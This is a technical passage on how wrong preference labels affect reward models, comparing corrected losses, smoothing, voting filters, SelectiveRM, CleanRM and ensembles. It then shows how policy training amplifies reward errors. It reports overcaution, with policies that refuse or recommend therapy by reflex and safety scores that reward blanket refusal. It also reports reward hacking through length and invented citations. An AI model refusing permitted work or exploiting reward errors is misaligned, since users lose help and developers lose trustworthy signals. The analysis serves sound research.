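Matching models or critiques to categories still leaves wrong labels in the training data, so developers can also change what a reward model learns from each label. The right change depends on whether every label is equally likely to be flipped, whether a trained model can be used to find the wrong ones, and whether developers have a small set of labels they trust.

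### When every label has the same known flip rate

Suppose that the noise is uniform and that the developer knows the flip rate e. Write ℓ for the ordinary loss on a label. The developer wants a new loss, L, whose average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. The same should hold for whichever of the two labels is correct, which gives two equations:

(1 − e) × L(A wins) + e × L(B wins) = ℓ(A wins)

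e × L(A wins) + (1 − e) × L(B wins) = ℓ(B wins)

Multiplying the top equation by 1 − e and the bottom one by e, then subtracting, removes L(B wins) and leaves (1 − 2e) × L(A wins) on the left. The corrected loss is therefore

L(given label) = ((1 − e) × ℓ(given label) − e × ℓ(reverse label)) / (1 − 2e)

Pan and colleagues derive a more general version with separate flip rates for positive and negative labels. *Provably Robust DPO* applies the version with a single flip rate to policies trained directly on preference pairs.

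When e is 0.2, the formula multiplies the loss on the given label by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the loss on its reverse. If the correct response in a pair scores one point above the other, the ordinary loss is 0.313 when the label is right and 1.313 when it is wrong. The corrected loss is −0.020 for the right label and 1.647 for the wrong one. Since 80 percent of labels are right, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, the same as the loss on clean labels. Without the correction, the average would be 0.513.

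The correction is unbiased in this sense at any flip rate below one half, but a single label becomes less reliable as the flip rate rises. The table shows the corrected loss for the same pair.

| Flip rate | Loss if the label is right | Loss if it is wrong | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 20% | −0.02 | 1.65 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
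| 28% | −0.32 | 1.95 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| 40% | −1.69 | 3.31 | 0.31 | 2.45 |

The two possible losses differ by the reward gap divided by 1 − 2e, so the standard deviation is

gap × √(e(1 − e)) / (1 − 2e)

As e approaches one half, the divisor approaches zero and the variance grows without limit. At one half, the labels are random, so no formula can recover the preference from them.

The corrected loss also has no lower limit. As a model widens the gap in favour of the recorded label, the ordinary loss approaches zero, but the corrected loss at e = 0.2 keeps falling by about a third of a point for every extra point of gap. A large network that makes several passes over the data can keep lowering the loss by memorising the labels, including the wrong ones. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a fixed model, not one already fitted to these particular flips.

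### Label smoothing and forward correction

Label smoothing looks similar but does nearly the opposite. It minimises

(1 − α) × ℓ(given label) + α × ℓ(reverse label)

where α is a small number such as 0.1. This adds some of the reverse loss, while the corrected loss subtracts it. In effect, smoothing mixes further uniform noise into the labels. If 90 percent of people prefer a response, clean labels imply a reward gap of 2.20, and labels with a flip rate of 20 percent imply 1.05. Smoothing those noisy labels with α at 0.2 shrinks the gap to 0.59, whereas the corrected loss restores it to 2.20.

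Smoothing can still help a model that would otherwise memorise its data. With α at 0.2, the loss on a pair is lowest at a gap of 1.39, so widening the gap beyond that on a wrongly labelled pair does not reduce the loss. The benefit may be small in practice. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained reward models on 40,000 pairs with and without smoothing. With smoothing, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 68.8 to 68.5 percent for one base model and rose from 74.5 to 74.7 percent for another.

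Forward correction takes a different approach. It leaves the model's scores alone but adjusts the predicted probability before comparing it with the label. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability p of being the true winner, training minimises the negative logarithm of the chance of seeing that label after random flips:

−log((1 − e)p + e(1 − p))

With enough data and the right flip rate, forward correction and the corrected loss both lead to the clean gap, but they affect individual pairs very differently. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap towards the recorded label when e and α are both 0.2. A negative number means the loss pushes the gap away from that label.

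| Probability the model gives the recorded label | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss | Label smoothing | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.28 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.38 | −0.15 | 0.04 |

When the model's prediction strongly contradicts a label, the corrected loss has its largest gradient, and other labels have to cancel the error if that label is wrong. With forward correction, the label has almost no effect. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the model is wrong, it learns slowly from the pairs that could correct it.

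### Finding wrong labels by vote

A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can try to identify individual wrong labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25 percent of the training pairs, so even after training on these pairs, the models on average scored the rejected response higher.

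Some of these labels are plainly wrong. When a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the crowdworker chose the response "That's a tough one" over one that gave several sensible study tips. The average gap for this pair was −5.86.

To check the votes more widely, the team sorted a validation set by average gap and had GPT-4 label it. GPT-4's labels matched the original ones on 16 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54 percent of a group with gaps near zero, and 96 percent of the 500 with the highest. Such votes seem to separate probable mistakes from close calls, at least when measured against GPT-4's labels.

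The team then divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest 20 percent of pairs did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next 20 percent got about half the pairs right. When the team reversed the labels of the lowest 20 percent, models trained on them did about as well as models trained on ordinary pairs.

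This is weaker evidence of labelling errors than it seems. The ten models predict most validation labels correctly, so a new model trained only on pairs whose labels disagree with their predictions will learn to predict the opposite, and will do badly on validation whether the training labels are mistakes or unusual preferences. The comparison with GPT-4 is more informative because GPT-4 wasn't trained on these labels.

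A follow-up, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), trained on the full dataset and reversed only the lowest 10 percent of labels. It also tested a softer method that replaces every label with a target probability, σ(average gap). An average gap of −2 gives the chosen response a target of 12 percent, a gap of 0 gives 50 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. The original label then affects training only through its influence on the ten models, so the method amounts to training one reward model to imitate the average of ten.

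The ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, while the models trained on reversed or softened labels remained stable. The ordinary model had the higher peak on the original validation labels, but not on labels that GPT-4 had checked. The team concludes that the higher peak came from fitting noise that the training and validation labels share.

The team also trained policies with each reward model and had GPT-4-turbo compare them with a policy from ordinary RLHF on 100 prompts per test.

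| Change to reward-model training | Harmlessness: wins, ties, losses | Helpfulness: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Wider gaps for strong preferences, original labels | 22, 72, 6 | 21, 58, 21 |
| Reversed labels | 66, 24, 10 | 20, 60, 20 |
| Soft targets | 69, 24, 7 | 24, 60, 16 |

Changing the labels clearly improved harmlessness but made little difference to helpfulness. The team suggests that comparisons involving harmful prompts may have been noisier. All the experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter base model, and GPT-4 models both cleaned the validation labels and judged most of the results. The team acknowledges it had no clean human test set.

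### What a filter can remove by mistake

Filtering labels by a vote among reward models can discard or reverse unusual preferences as if they were mistakes. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer one response, 20 percent prefer the other, and every annotator records an honest choice. Well-trained models will favour the more popular response on all such pairs, so the filter will remove or reverse the 20 percent of labels that favour the other. A reward gap of 1.39 would match the original split, but the remaining labels are unanimous, so they no longer keep the model from widening the gap.

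Unusual preferences often follow a pattern. In the study by Verhoeven and colleagues, for example, reward models had to memorise labels that favoured very short answers and refusals. A filter is likely to discard such labels, and the model is then more likely to keep favouring long, compliant answers. Pan and colleagues warn that filtering can remove examples that are hard but correctly labelled.

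Voting among reward models, like voting among annotators, fails when most annotators make the same mistake. The models learn the mistake, so the vote flags the correct labels as wrong. Adding more models won't help if they all learned from the same labels.

### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Uniform correction and voting don't account for some comparisons being harder to label than others, even when a developer knows this. The December 2025 paper *When Human Preferences Flip* adjusts forward correction for these differences by replacing the single rate e with an estimate for each pair.

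A logistic regression estimates the flip rate from three kinds of features. Response length may matter because annotators tire of reading long responses. The probability that the language model assigns to the text may matter because unusual text can be hard to follow. The model's reward scores for the two responses help to show how close the comparison is. For each feature, the regression uses the average over the two responses and the size of the difference between them, so the estimate doesn't depend on which response the annotator chose.

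Training first warms up the flip-rate model, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model. When the estimated flip rate for a pair is 50 percent, the pair does not affect the language model. Above 50 percent, training pushes the language model towards the response that the annotator rejected, so the method can reverse a label without a separate filter.

The experiments used DPO, so accuracy here means how well the policy's implied rewards rank test pairs. The table gives results for a 1-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback.

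| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Uniform corrected loss | Flip rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Accuracy in the last column is suspiciously higher with 40 percent of labels reversed than with 10 percent, probably because of how the team simulated the noise. It computed a flip probability for each pair from the same kinds of features and reversed every label whose probability was above 0.8. The reversals therefore followed a fixed rule, and a model that learns the rule can undo most of the damage. If the team had reversed 40 percent of labels at random, each label would have kept only about 4 percent of its information on close pairs, and no loss function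 could have restored the rest. The team did make the task harder by limiting the flip-rate model to the length features.

The top row is more relevant to real data because it shows results without added noise. There, the new method was 5 points more accurate than ordinary DPO, but the win rate of its generated responses was no higher (66.9 percent, against 67.0 percent). With Llama-3.1-8B and 40 percent of labels reversed, the new method scored 78.9 percent and the best of the other methods scored 66.6 percent.

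The larger difficulty is that noise can't be distinguished from real disagreement using labels alone. Suppose that 70 percent of labels on some kind of pair favour response A. This could mean that 70 percent of people prefer A and every label is right, or that 90 percent prefer A and annotators reversed a quarter of the labels. Both explanations predict the same data. The paper proves that its loss leads to the right preferences if the flip rates are right, and that its flip rates converge if the preferences are right. If both start out wrong, neither proof applies, and the result depends on whether the chosen features predict mistakes.

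### Leaving inconsistent labels unmatched

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (May 2026) instead assumes that similar responses should have similar labels. Its method, SelectiveRM, uses labels on single responses, such as "good" or "bad", rather than preference pairs.

Optimal transport is a way of matching two collections of items at the lowest total cost. Here, one collection contains the recorded labels and the other contains the reward model's current predictions. The cost of matching response i's label with the prediction for response j is

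distance between the two responses' embeddings + loss between label i and prediction j

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content, so the penalty for a match is low when the two responses are similar and the prediction fits the label. Suppose nine of ten similar answers are labeled "good" and the other is labeled "bad". The model will predict "good" for all ten, so the "bad" label doesn't fit the prediction for any of them. Matching it with a "bad" prediction for a less similar answer adds a penalty for the distance between their embeddings.

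Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, so outlier labels would still affect training. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the total and leaves out the part with the highest matching cost. It then updates the reward model on the matched labels and repeats the matching as the predictions change. The paper proves that the true loss on the selected samples is at most the matching cost plus a term for the noise that remains among them. The bound doesn't cover the samples left out.

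The developer has to choose κ, and the paper sets it to one minus the estimated share of wrong labels. The estimate is the fraction of samples flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
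| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF has about 160,800 training pairs, half the number of samples in the table, so the estimate seems to treat each response separately, with chosen responses labelled good and rejected ones bad. The figures therefore aren't flip rates. A mediocre answer that beat a worse one would be labelled good, and a classifier that considers the answer alone would count that label as wrong, inflating the estimates for datasets of comparisons. The HH-RLHF figure is somewhat above the one third of wrong labels that Wu's agreement rate implies. Setting κ from these estimates would discard 39 percent of HH-RLHF and nearly half of SHP, a dataset built from Reddit users' votes.

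The low estimates may also be wrong, because a classifier can learn a consistent bias as easily as a real preference. For example, Cleanlab won't flag labels from a judge that always favours confident answers. The paper treats the three datasets with low estimates as nearly clean and uses them for its experiments.

In the main experiment, the team reversed about 20 percent of the training labels and trained a small network on top of a frozen reward model. They measured performance with R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. SelectiveRM raised R² over ordinary training from 0.09 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.40 to 0.46 on UltraFeedback and from 0.64 to 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Performance was best when κ was close to the true share of clean labels, so a poor noise estimate would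 reduce the gain. A variant that ignored the embeddings but still left out the highest-cost matches reached 0.28, 0.45 and 0.75, which suggests that leaving samples out matters more than comparing similar responses.

### CleanRM and a small set of trusted labels

CleanRM, which Pan and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps every sample and uses trusted labels to estimate each one's flip rates. A developer could get trusted labels from expert checks or by having several people label the same response. Like SelectiveRM, which came from some of the same researchers, CleanRM uses labels on single responses.

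**Stage one estimates the noise.** A small network predicts two rates for each response: μ, the probability that annotation turns a good label into a bad one, and ν, the probability of the reverse. CleanRM uses them to convert each recorded label r, which is 1 or 0, into an estimate of the true one:

estimated true label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. Neither value is a possible label, but on average the corrected values equal the true label. A truly good response gets a recorded 1 in 90 percent of cases, and 0.9 × 1.17 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1. The same calculation for a truly bad response gives 0.

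CleanRM then uses optimal transport to compare the noisy samples, with their estimated true labels, to the trusted samples. The mismatch between two samples again combines the distance between their embeddings with the difference between their labels. Training adjusts the predicted flip rates to make the two sets match as closely as possible. If annotators often marked evasive answers as good, but similar answers in the trusted set are labeled bad, the network can reduce the mismatch by raising ν for evasive answers.

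**Stage two trains the reward model.** It uses the corrected loss, with each response's own rates:

loss for a "good" label = ((1 − ν) × ℓ(good) − μ × ℓ(bad)) / (1 − μ − ν)

loss for a "bad" label = ((1 − μ) × ℓ(bad) − ν × ℓ(good)) / (1 − μ − ν)

When μ and ν both equal e, these reduce to the uniform formula. The loss is unbiased if the estimated rates are correct and μ + ν is below 1 for every response. The proof that stage one finds the correct rates requires stronger conditions, including that almost every noisy sample is close to trusted examples of both good and bad responses. A small trusted set can only approximately meet this last condition.

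The experiments used HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, with ratings converted to good or bad. The team set aside 5 percent of the training data as the trusted set, which is under 2,000 responses for HelpSteer. It then reversed some of the remaining labels, with probabilities that depended on another reward model's predictions. The table compares CleanRM with ordinary training and with four of the twenty other methods tested. Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and label, so lower is better.

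| Method | R²: HelpSteer | R²: UltraFeedback | R²: PKU-SafeRLHF | Absolute error: HelpSteer | Absolute error: UltraFeedback | Absolute error: PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 | 0.197 | 0.296 | 0.231 |
| NDX | 0.258 | 0.443 | 0.757 | **0.076** | 0.224 | 0.175 |
| OGC | 0.275 | 0.441 | 0.757 | 0.167 | **0.157** | **0.075** |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 | 0.119 | 0.161 | 0.112 |
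| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 | 0.129 | 0.210 | 0.085 |
| CleanRM | **0.343** | **0.483** | **0.803** | 0.163 | 0.204 | 0.105 |

CleanRM has the highest R² on all three datasets. It also has the lowest mean squared error, which follows from the R² result because R² is calculated from squared error. CleanRM's lead over TrainRef, which also uses trusted labels, is clear on HelpSteer but small on UltraFeedback.

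CleanRM doesn't have the lowest absolute error on any of the datasets, and on HelpSteer its absolute error is more than twice that of NDX. But squared error is a better measure of whether predicted probabilities are right, because absolute error rewards overconfidence. If a response has a 70 percent chance of being good, a prediction of 1 minimizes expected absolute error, while a prediction of 0.7 minimizes expected squared error. The results don't include pairwise accuracy.

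The team also tested each stage separately.

| Flip rates | Loss | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One rate for all samples | Corrected | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Estimated for each sample | Forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Estimated for each sample | Corrected | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a flip rate for each sample, instead of one rate for all, raised R² by 0.24 on HelpSteer, 0.06 on UltraFeedback and 0.11 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Some advantage was inevitable because the simulated noise varied between samples. In the bottom two rows, the corrected loss did better than forward correction on every dataset. This is a fairer test of the losses than the DPO experiments, which changed the loss and the flip rates together. These experiments trained a small network on top of an existing reward model,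 so the corrected loss might lose its advantage in a large network, which has more capacity to memorise labels.

### Safety results and limits of CleanRM

Pan and colleagues next trained two policies against reward models that had learned from PKU-SafeRLHF's severity labels. They tested the policies on three sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The scores are the shares of responses that DeepSeek-V4 Flash judged safe.

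| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 66.5% | 28.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TrainRef | 74.9% | 44.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, CleanRM | 79.4% | 51.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | 52.2% | 39.9% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TrainRef | 66.7% | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CleanRM | 69.6% | 58.2% | 57.5% |

CleanRM produced the safest policy in all six comparisons. But the judge counted every refusal as safe, and the tests contained no ordinary requests. A policy that refused everything would score 100 percent, so the results don't show whether the safer policies were less useful. The policies also trained for only 20 steps, too few to show how the reward models perform in longer training.

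All these experiments used simulated noise, and those that varied the flip rate used values from 5 to 20 percent. The tests therefore cover good annotators but not those who agree with each other only 60 percent of the time, whose flip rate is about 28 percent or higher.

At these noise levels, the trusted set didn't have to be large. On UltraFeedback, the benefit levelled off at about 60 percent of the trusted samples, or 3 percent of the training data. With a fifth of the trusted samples and a flip rate of 20 percent, R² stayed above 0.47. It's hard to tell how much the noisy labels added without a comparison to a model trained on the trusted labels alone, because a network that starts from a capable reward model may not need many examples.

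Most reward models learn from pairs of responses, but Pan and colleagues leave the extension to pairs for future work. The corrected loss already works for pairs, but the method still lacks a way to estimate each pair's flip rate by comparing it with similar trusted pairs. This is harder because two pairs can have similar prompts even when their responses differ in unrelated ways.

CleanRM also treats its trusted labels as correct. If annotators agree with each other 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of three would still get about 19 percent of the labels wrong. Where people's preferences differ, the method will count those that differ from the trusted annotators' preferences as noise.

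### Making wrong labels harder to memorise

The Bayesian non-negative reward model of Duan and colleagues limits the kinds of scores it can learn, rather than estimating flip rates. This makes odd labels harder to fit.

An ordinary reward model calculates its score from thousands of internal features, with positive and negative weights. Duan and colleagues replace these with factors that can't be negative, each with a weight that can't be negative either. The score is

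r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

where θ measures how strongly each factor is present in the response and Φ is the factor's weight across the whole dataset. The model learns a probability distribution for each θ and Φ, not a single value. Training maximises the probability of the labels minus a penalty, η times the distance between these distributions and ones that favour values near zero. Most factors therefore stay close to zero unless many pairs support them. A single wrong label rarely justifies a new factor.

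Duan and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 40,000 pairs and reversed 10 to 40 percent of the labels. At 40 percent, their method improved on an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by up to 16.7 percent and roughly matched an ordinary model trained with 10 to 20 percent noise. Without added noise, it scored 74.2 percent on held-out pairs and the ordinary model scored 68.8 percent, so part of its advantage comes from better generalisation rather than tolerance of noise.

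The method may also help with some biases that a uniform correction can't remove. On RM-Bench pairs where the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for the one trained with this method. But the penalty can't distinguish a bias from a preference if both appear throughout the data. Further training with this method also raised a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench average only slightly, from 93.1 to 93.6. The developer still has to tune η.

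### Choosing a method when the flip rate is unknown

A developer can start by having a second annotator label a few hundred random pairs, then use the agreement rate to roughly estimate the flip rate, the share of labels that are reversed. Some disagreements may reflect real differences in preference rather than mistakes, in which case fewer labels need correcting.

Because of this uncertainty, underestimating the flip rate is safer than overestimating it. Suppose that 90 percent of people prefer a response, so the correct gap is 2.20. If the true flip rate is 28 percent and the developer assumes 15, the corrected loss raises the gap from 0.74 to 1.11, only part of the way to 2.20. If the true rate is 15 percent and the developer assumes 28, the formula implies that 114 percent of people prefer the response. No finite gap can match that figure, so training widens the gap without limit.

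When noise is uniform and data is plentiful, correcting for noisy labels helps little if the reward model is only used to pick the best of several responses. It is more useful for reinforcement learning, where the size of the differences between reward scores matters.

The correction does harm when annotators share a bias. If they choose a false answer 80 percent of the time and the developer assumes a flip rate of 20 percent, the corrected loss trains the model as if everyone had chosen the false answer. Label smoothing, voting and partial transport can't fix this, because they all rely on the same biased data to determine which labels are correct. Only outside information, such as expert fact-checking, can reveal the problem.

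For this reason, a developer with a few hundred trusted labels should probably use them for testing before using them for training. Random errors in a test set lower every model's score without changing which model is best, but shared biases favour models that have learned the same bias. With 500 trusted pairs, a measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to detect a large improvement over ordinary training but not to choose between two methods that differ by a point. CleanRM's approach is worth trying if the trusted set is larger and errors clearly vary with the kind of response.

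Voting doesn't require an estimate of the flip rate, but people should check a sample of the flagged pairs before a developer changes any labels. Reversing a group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If about half are wrong, softening or dropping them loses little information. If the flagged labels come mostly from one category or one group of annotators, they may reflect a different standard, which the developer should identify before removing them.

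## What happens when a policy is trained on the flawed reward

Correcting labels can improve the policy, as it did in the safety tests by Pan and colleagues, but some errors always remain in the reward model. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that policy training amplifies these errors. Training searches for responses with high scores, so it also finds responses that the reward model overrates.

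### Why selection magnifies errors

Suppose a policy writes 16 responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen response scores about 2.5. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of a high score on average. The chosen response is therefore about 1.25 better than average, and the other 1.25 points of its score are error, even though the errors average zero across all 16 responses. Choosing with an error-free reward model would have given a response 1.77 better than average.

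The reward model in this example ranks 75 percent of random pairs correctly, which isn't unusually bad. The table shows what happens when it chooses from more or fewer responses.

| Responses sampled | Score of chosen response, normal errors | True quality, normal errors | True quality, with rare large errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.55 |
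| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| 1,024 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 0.82 |

When the reward model's errors are normally distributed, sampling more responses and choosing the one with the highest score always improves expected true quality, but each fourfold increase adds less. Going from 4 to 16 responses adds 0.52, while going from 256 to 1,024 adds only 0.30. More sampling keeps helping because a response's expected quality is half its score, however high the score is, so the response with the highest score also has the highest expected quality.

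Quality declines only when very high scores come mostly from errors. In the last column, one response in a thousand is of exactly average quality but has a flaw, such as an impressive invented citation, that adds 10 points to its score. Such a flaw appears less than 2 percent of the time among 16 responses, but 64 percent of the time among 1,024, and the reward model then picks the flawed response. A test on random pairs would barely reveal the problem, because these flaws lower pairwise accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points.

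Systematic errors don't have to be rare to cause a decline in quality. If a reward model adds points for length, a policy can keep raising its score by writing more, even when its responses are already longer than readers want. Reinforcement learning can take this further than best-of-n sampling, which only picks from what the policy already writes. Each update makes the overrated behavior more common, and the next round of training starts from the updated policy.

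### Errors that do little harm

Some errors never reach the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how a simplified policy shifts probability between responses during reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, the push towards a response is

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

Training makes a response that scores below average less likely, so an error in its exact score usually doesn't matter unless it was one of the best responses. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect, but this guarantee holds only for a limited amount of training and weakens exponentially as training continues. Best-of-n sampling with a large n will still find these rare responses.

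An error in the reward model can even help the policy improve. Suppose that a policy writes a poor response 69 percent of the time, a mediocre one 30 percent of the time and an excellent one 1 percent of the time, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.16. The push towards a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.01 × 0.84, or 0.008, for the excellent response and 0.30 × 0.34, or 0.102, for the mediocre one. The policy will mostly learn to write mediocre responses, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay that way for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of 0, only the excellent one gets a positive push.

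Their proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a language model. The formula also shows how the same mistake can do harm, because the policy can get stuck producing a poor response that gets a mediocre score.

### Label noise and overoptimisation

Random label errors don't favour any kind of response, but there is evidence that they cause overoptimisation. The clearest comes from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used language models to simulate human feedback. It trained reward models on preferences from three sources and then optimised policies against them with increasing force. The sources were human crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from three OpenAI models and a variety of prompts, with 25 percent of the labels reversed at random.

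With human labels, win rates rose as policies earned more reward, then fell. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but with the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates didn't fall. Picking the best of 1,024 responses also looked much better than reinforcement learning with PPO under the single prompt, whereas PPO did better in the human results.

The GPT-4 prompt's labels were too consistent. One label differed from the majority of three others from the same source 10 percent of the time for the GPT-4 prompt, 35 percent for people and 43 percent for the noisy pool. The prompt's average judgement wasn't the problem, since it agreed with the majority of crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did.

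The team tested label noise and annotator variety separately to see which mattered. Without reversed labels, win rates kept rising with more samples, whether the labels came from one prompt or all 13 annotators. Reversing labels caused overoptimisation even with a single prompt, though the effect was strongest with all 13 annotators. When the team reversed 0, 17.5, 25 or 35 percent of labels, 25 percent was the lowest rate at which win rates fell, and more noise generally made the decline worse.

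Random errors probably had this effect because the dataset was small. With unlimited labels, uniform noise wouldn't change the order of the scores, but Dubois and colleagues had only about 10,000 pairs. At a flip rate of 25 percent, each label on a close pair carries a quarter of the information in a clean one, so the reward model learns about as much as it would from 2,500 clean labels. Its scores therefore contain more error, and a search for high scores is more likely to select responses that were scored too high.

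The team also had people judge policies trained on each source. The table gives their win rates against an older OpenAI model.

| Policy | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44% |
| PPO, noisy pool | 43% |
| PPO, single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| PPO, human labels | 55% |

Training on the noisy pool produced no improvement. This can't be attributed entirely to the reversed labels, since the pool also included models weaker than GPT-4. Human labels were also noisy but still produced the best policy, presumably because they recorded what the human judges wanted.

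The policies learned, in part, to write longer responses. Responses averaged 278 characters before preference training, 565 when the reward model picked the best of 16, and 683 after 40 steps of PPO on human labels. The crowdworkers preferred the longer response in 62 percent of pairs, so part of the increase reflects their preference for length. But the longer responses still contained invented facts, and the team couldn't tell whether accuracy had improved.

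### Ensembles of reward models

If errors come from a shortage of reliable labels, separately trained reward models should make partly different errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this with 25 percent of labels reversed. It used three kinds of five-model ensemble, which take the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models. Quan later compared the same three kinds with DMoERM.

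Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and all give another response 3.5. Averaging favours the first response, by 4 to 3.5, because of one model's high score. Taking the lowest score favours the second, by 3.5 to 3, and so does subtracting half the variance from the mean, by 3.5 to 2.

A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the original labels and judged the results. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious methods didn't.

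With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also limited real improvement. Disagreement within the ensemble started much higher when labels were noisy. During training, disagreement grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximised the mean reward, but by only about 20 percent when the reward included a variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses that some of the reward models scored too highly.

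An ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members differ. All five models learned from the same labels, so they would share any bias in those labels. The experiment included no such bias. Ensembles also looked less reliable in Quan's roleplay tests, where they overoptimised to varying degrees.

### Too much harmlessness

Training on several categories can distort a policy even if the reward model ranks responses well in each. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. For example, a policy would recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

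They compared the policy's scores with those of responses in the human comparison data. On harmlessness prompts, the policy scored near the top of that data's range, where the reward model had seen few examples. On helpfulness prompts, its scores were well within the usual range. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

A policy can score well on most prompts designed to provoke harm just by recognising and refusing them. Being helpful takes many different skills, so the policy learns it more slowly. If both categories contribute to the same reward, the policy will first increase its reward by learning to refuse.

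Anthropic's data collection method made this worse. Crowdworkers in the harmlessness task picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the reward model could learn what to avoid from the data, but there were few examples of good replies later in a hostile conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted the policy to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but the reward model had little basis for scoring that above a flat refusal.

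They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, but this left the reward model unchanged. For later data, they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response to a harmful request instead of the worst.

### Noise without a separate reward model

Noise also affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats the policy itself as a reward model, with an implied reward of

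β × log(probability of the response now / probability before training)

Fitting the labels therefore means changing these probabilities. Suppose that 90 percent of people prefer response A to B and β is 0.5. With clean labels, training should multiply the odds of writing A instead of B by 81. If annotators reverse a quarter of the labels, only 70 percent of the labels favor A, and the policy still shifts toward A but by much less, with a multiplier of 5.4.

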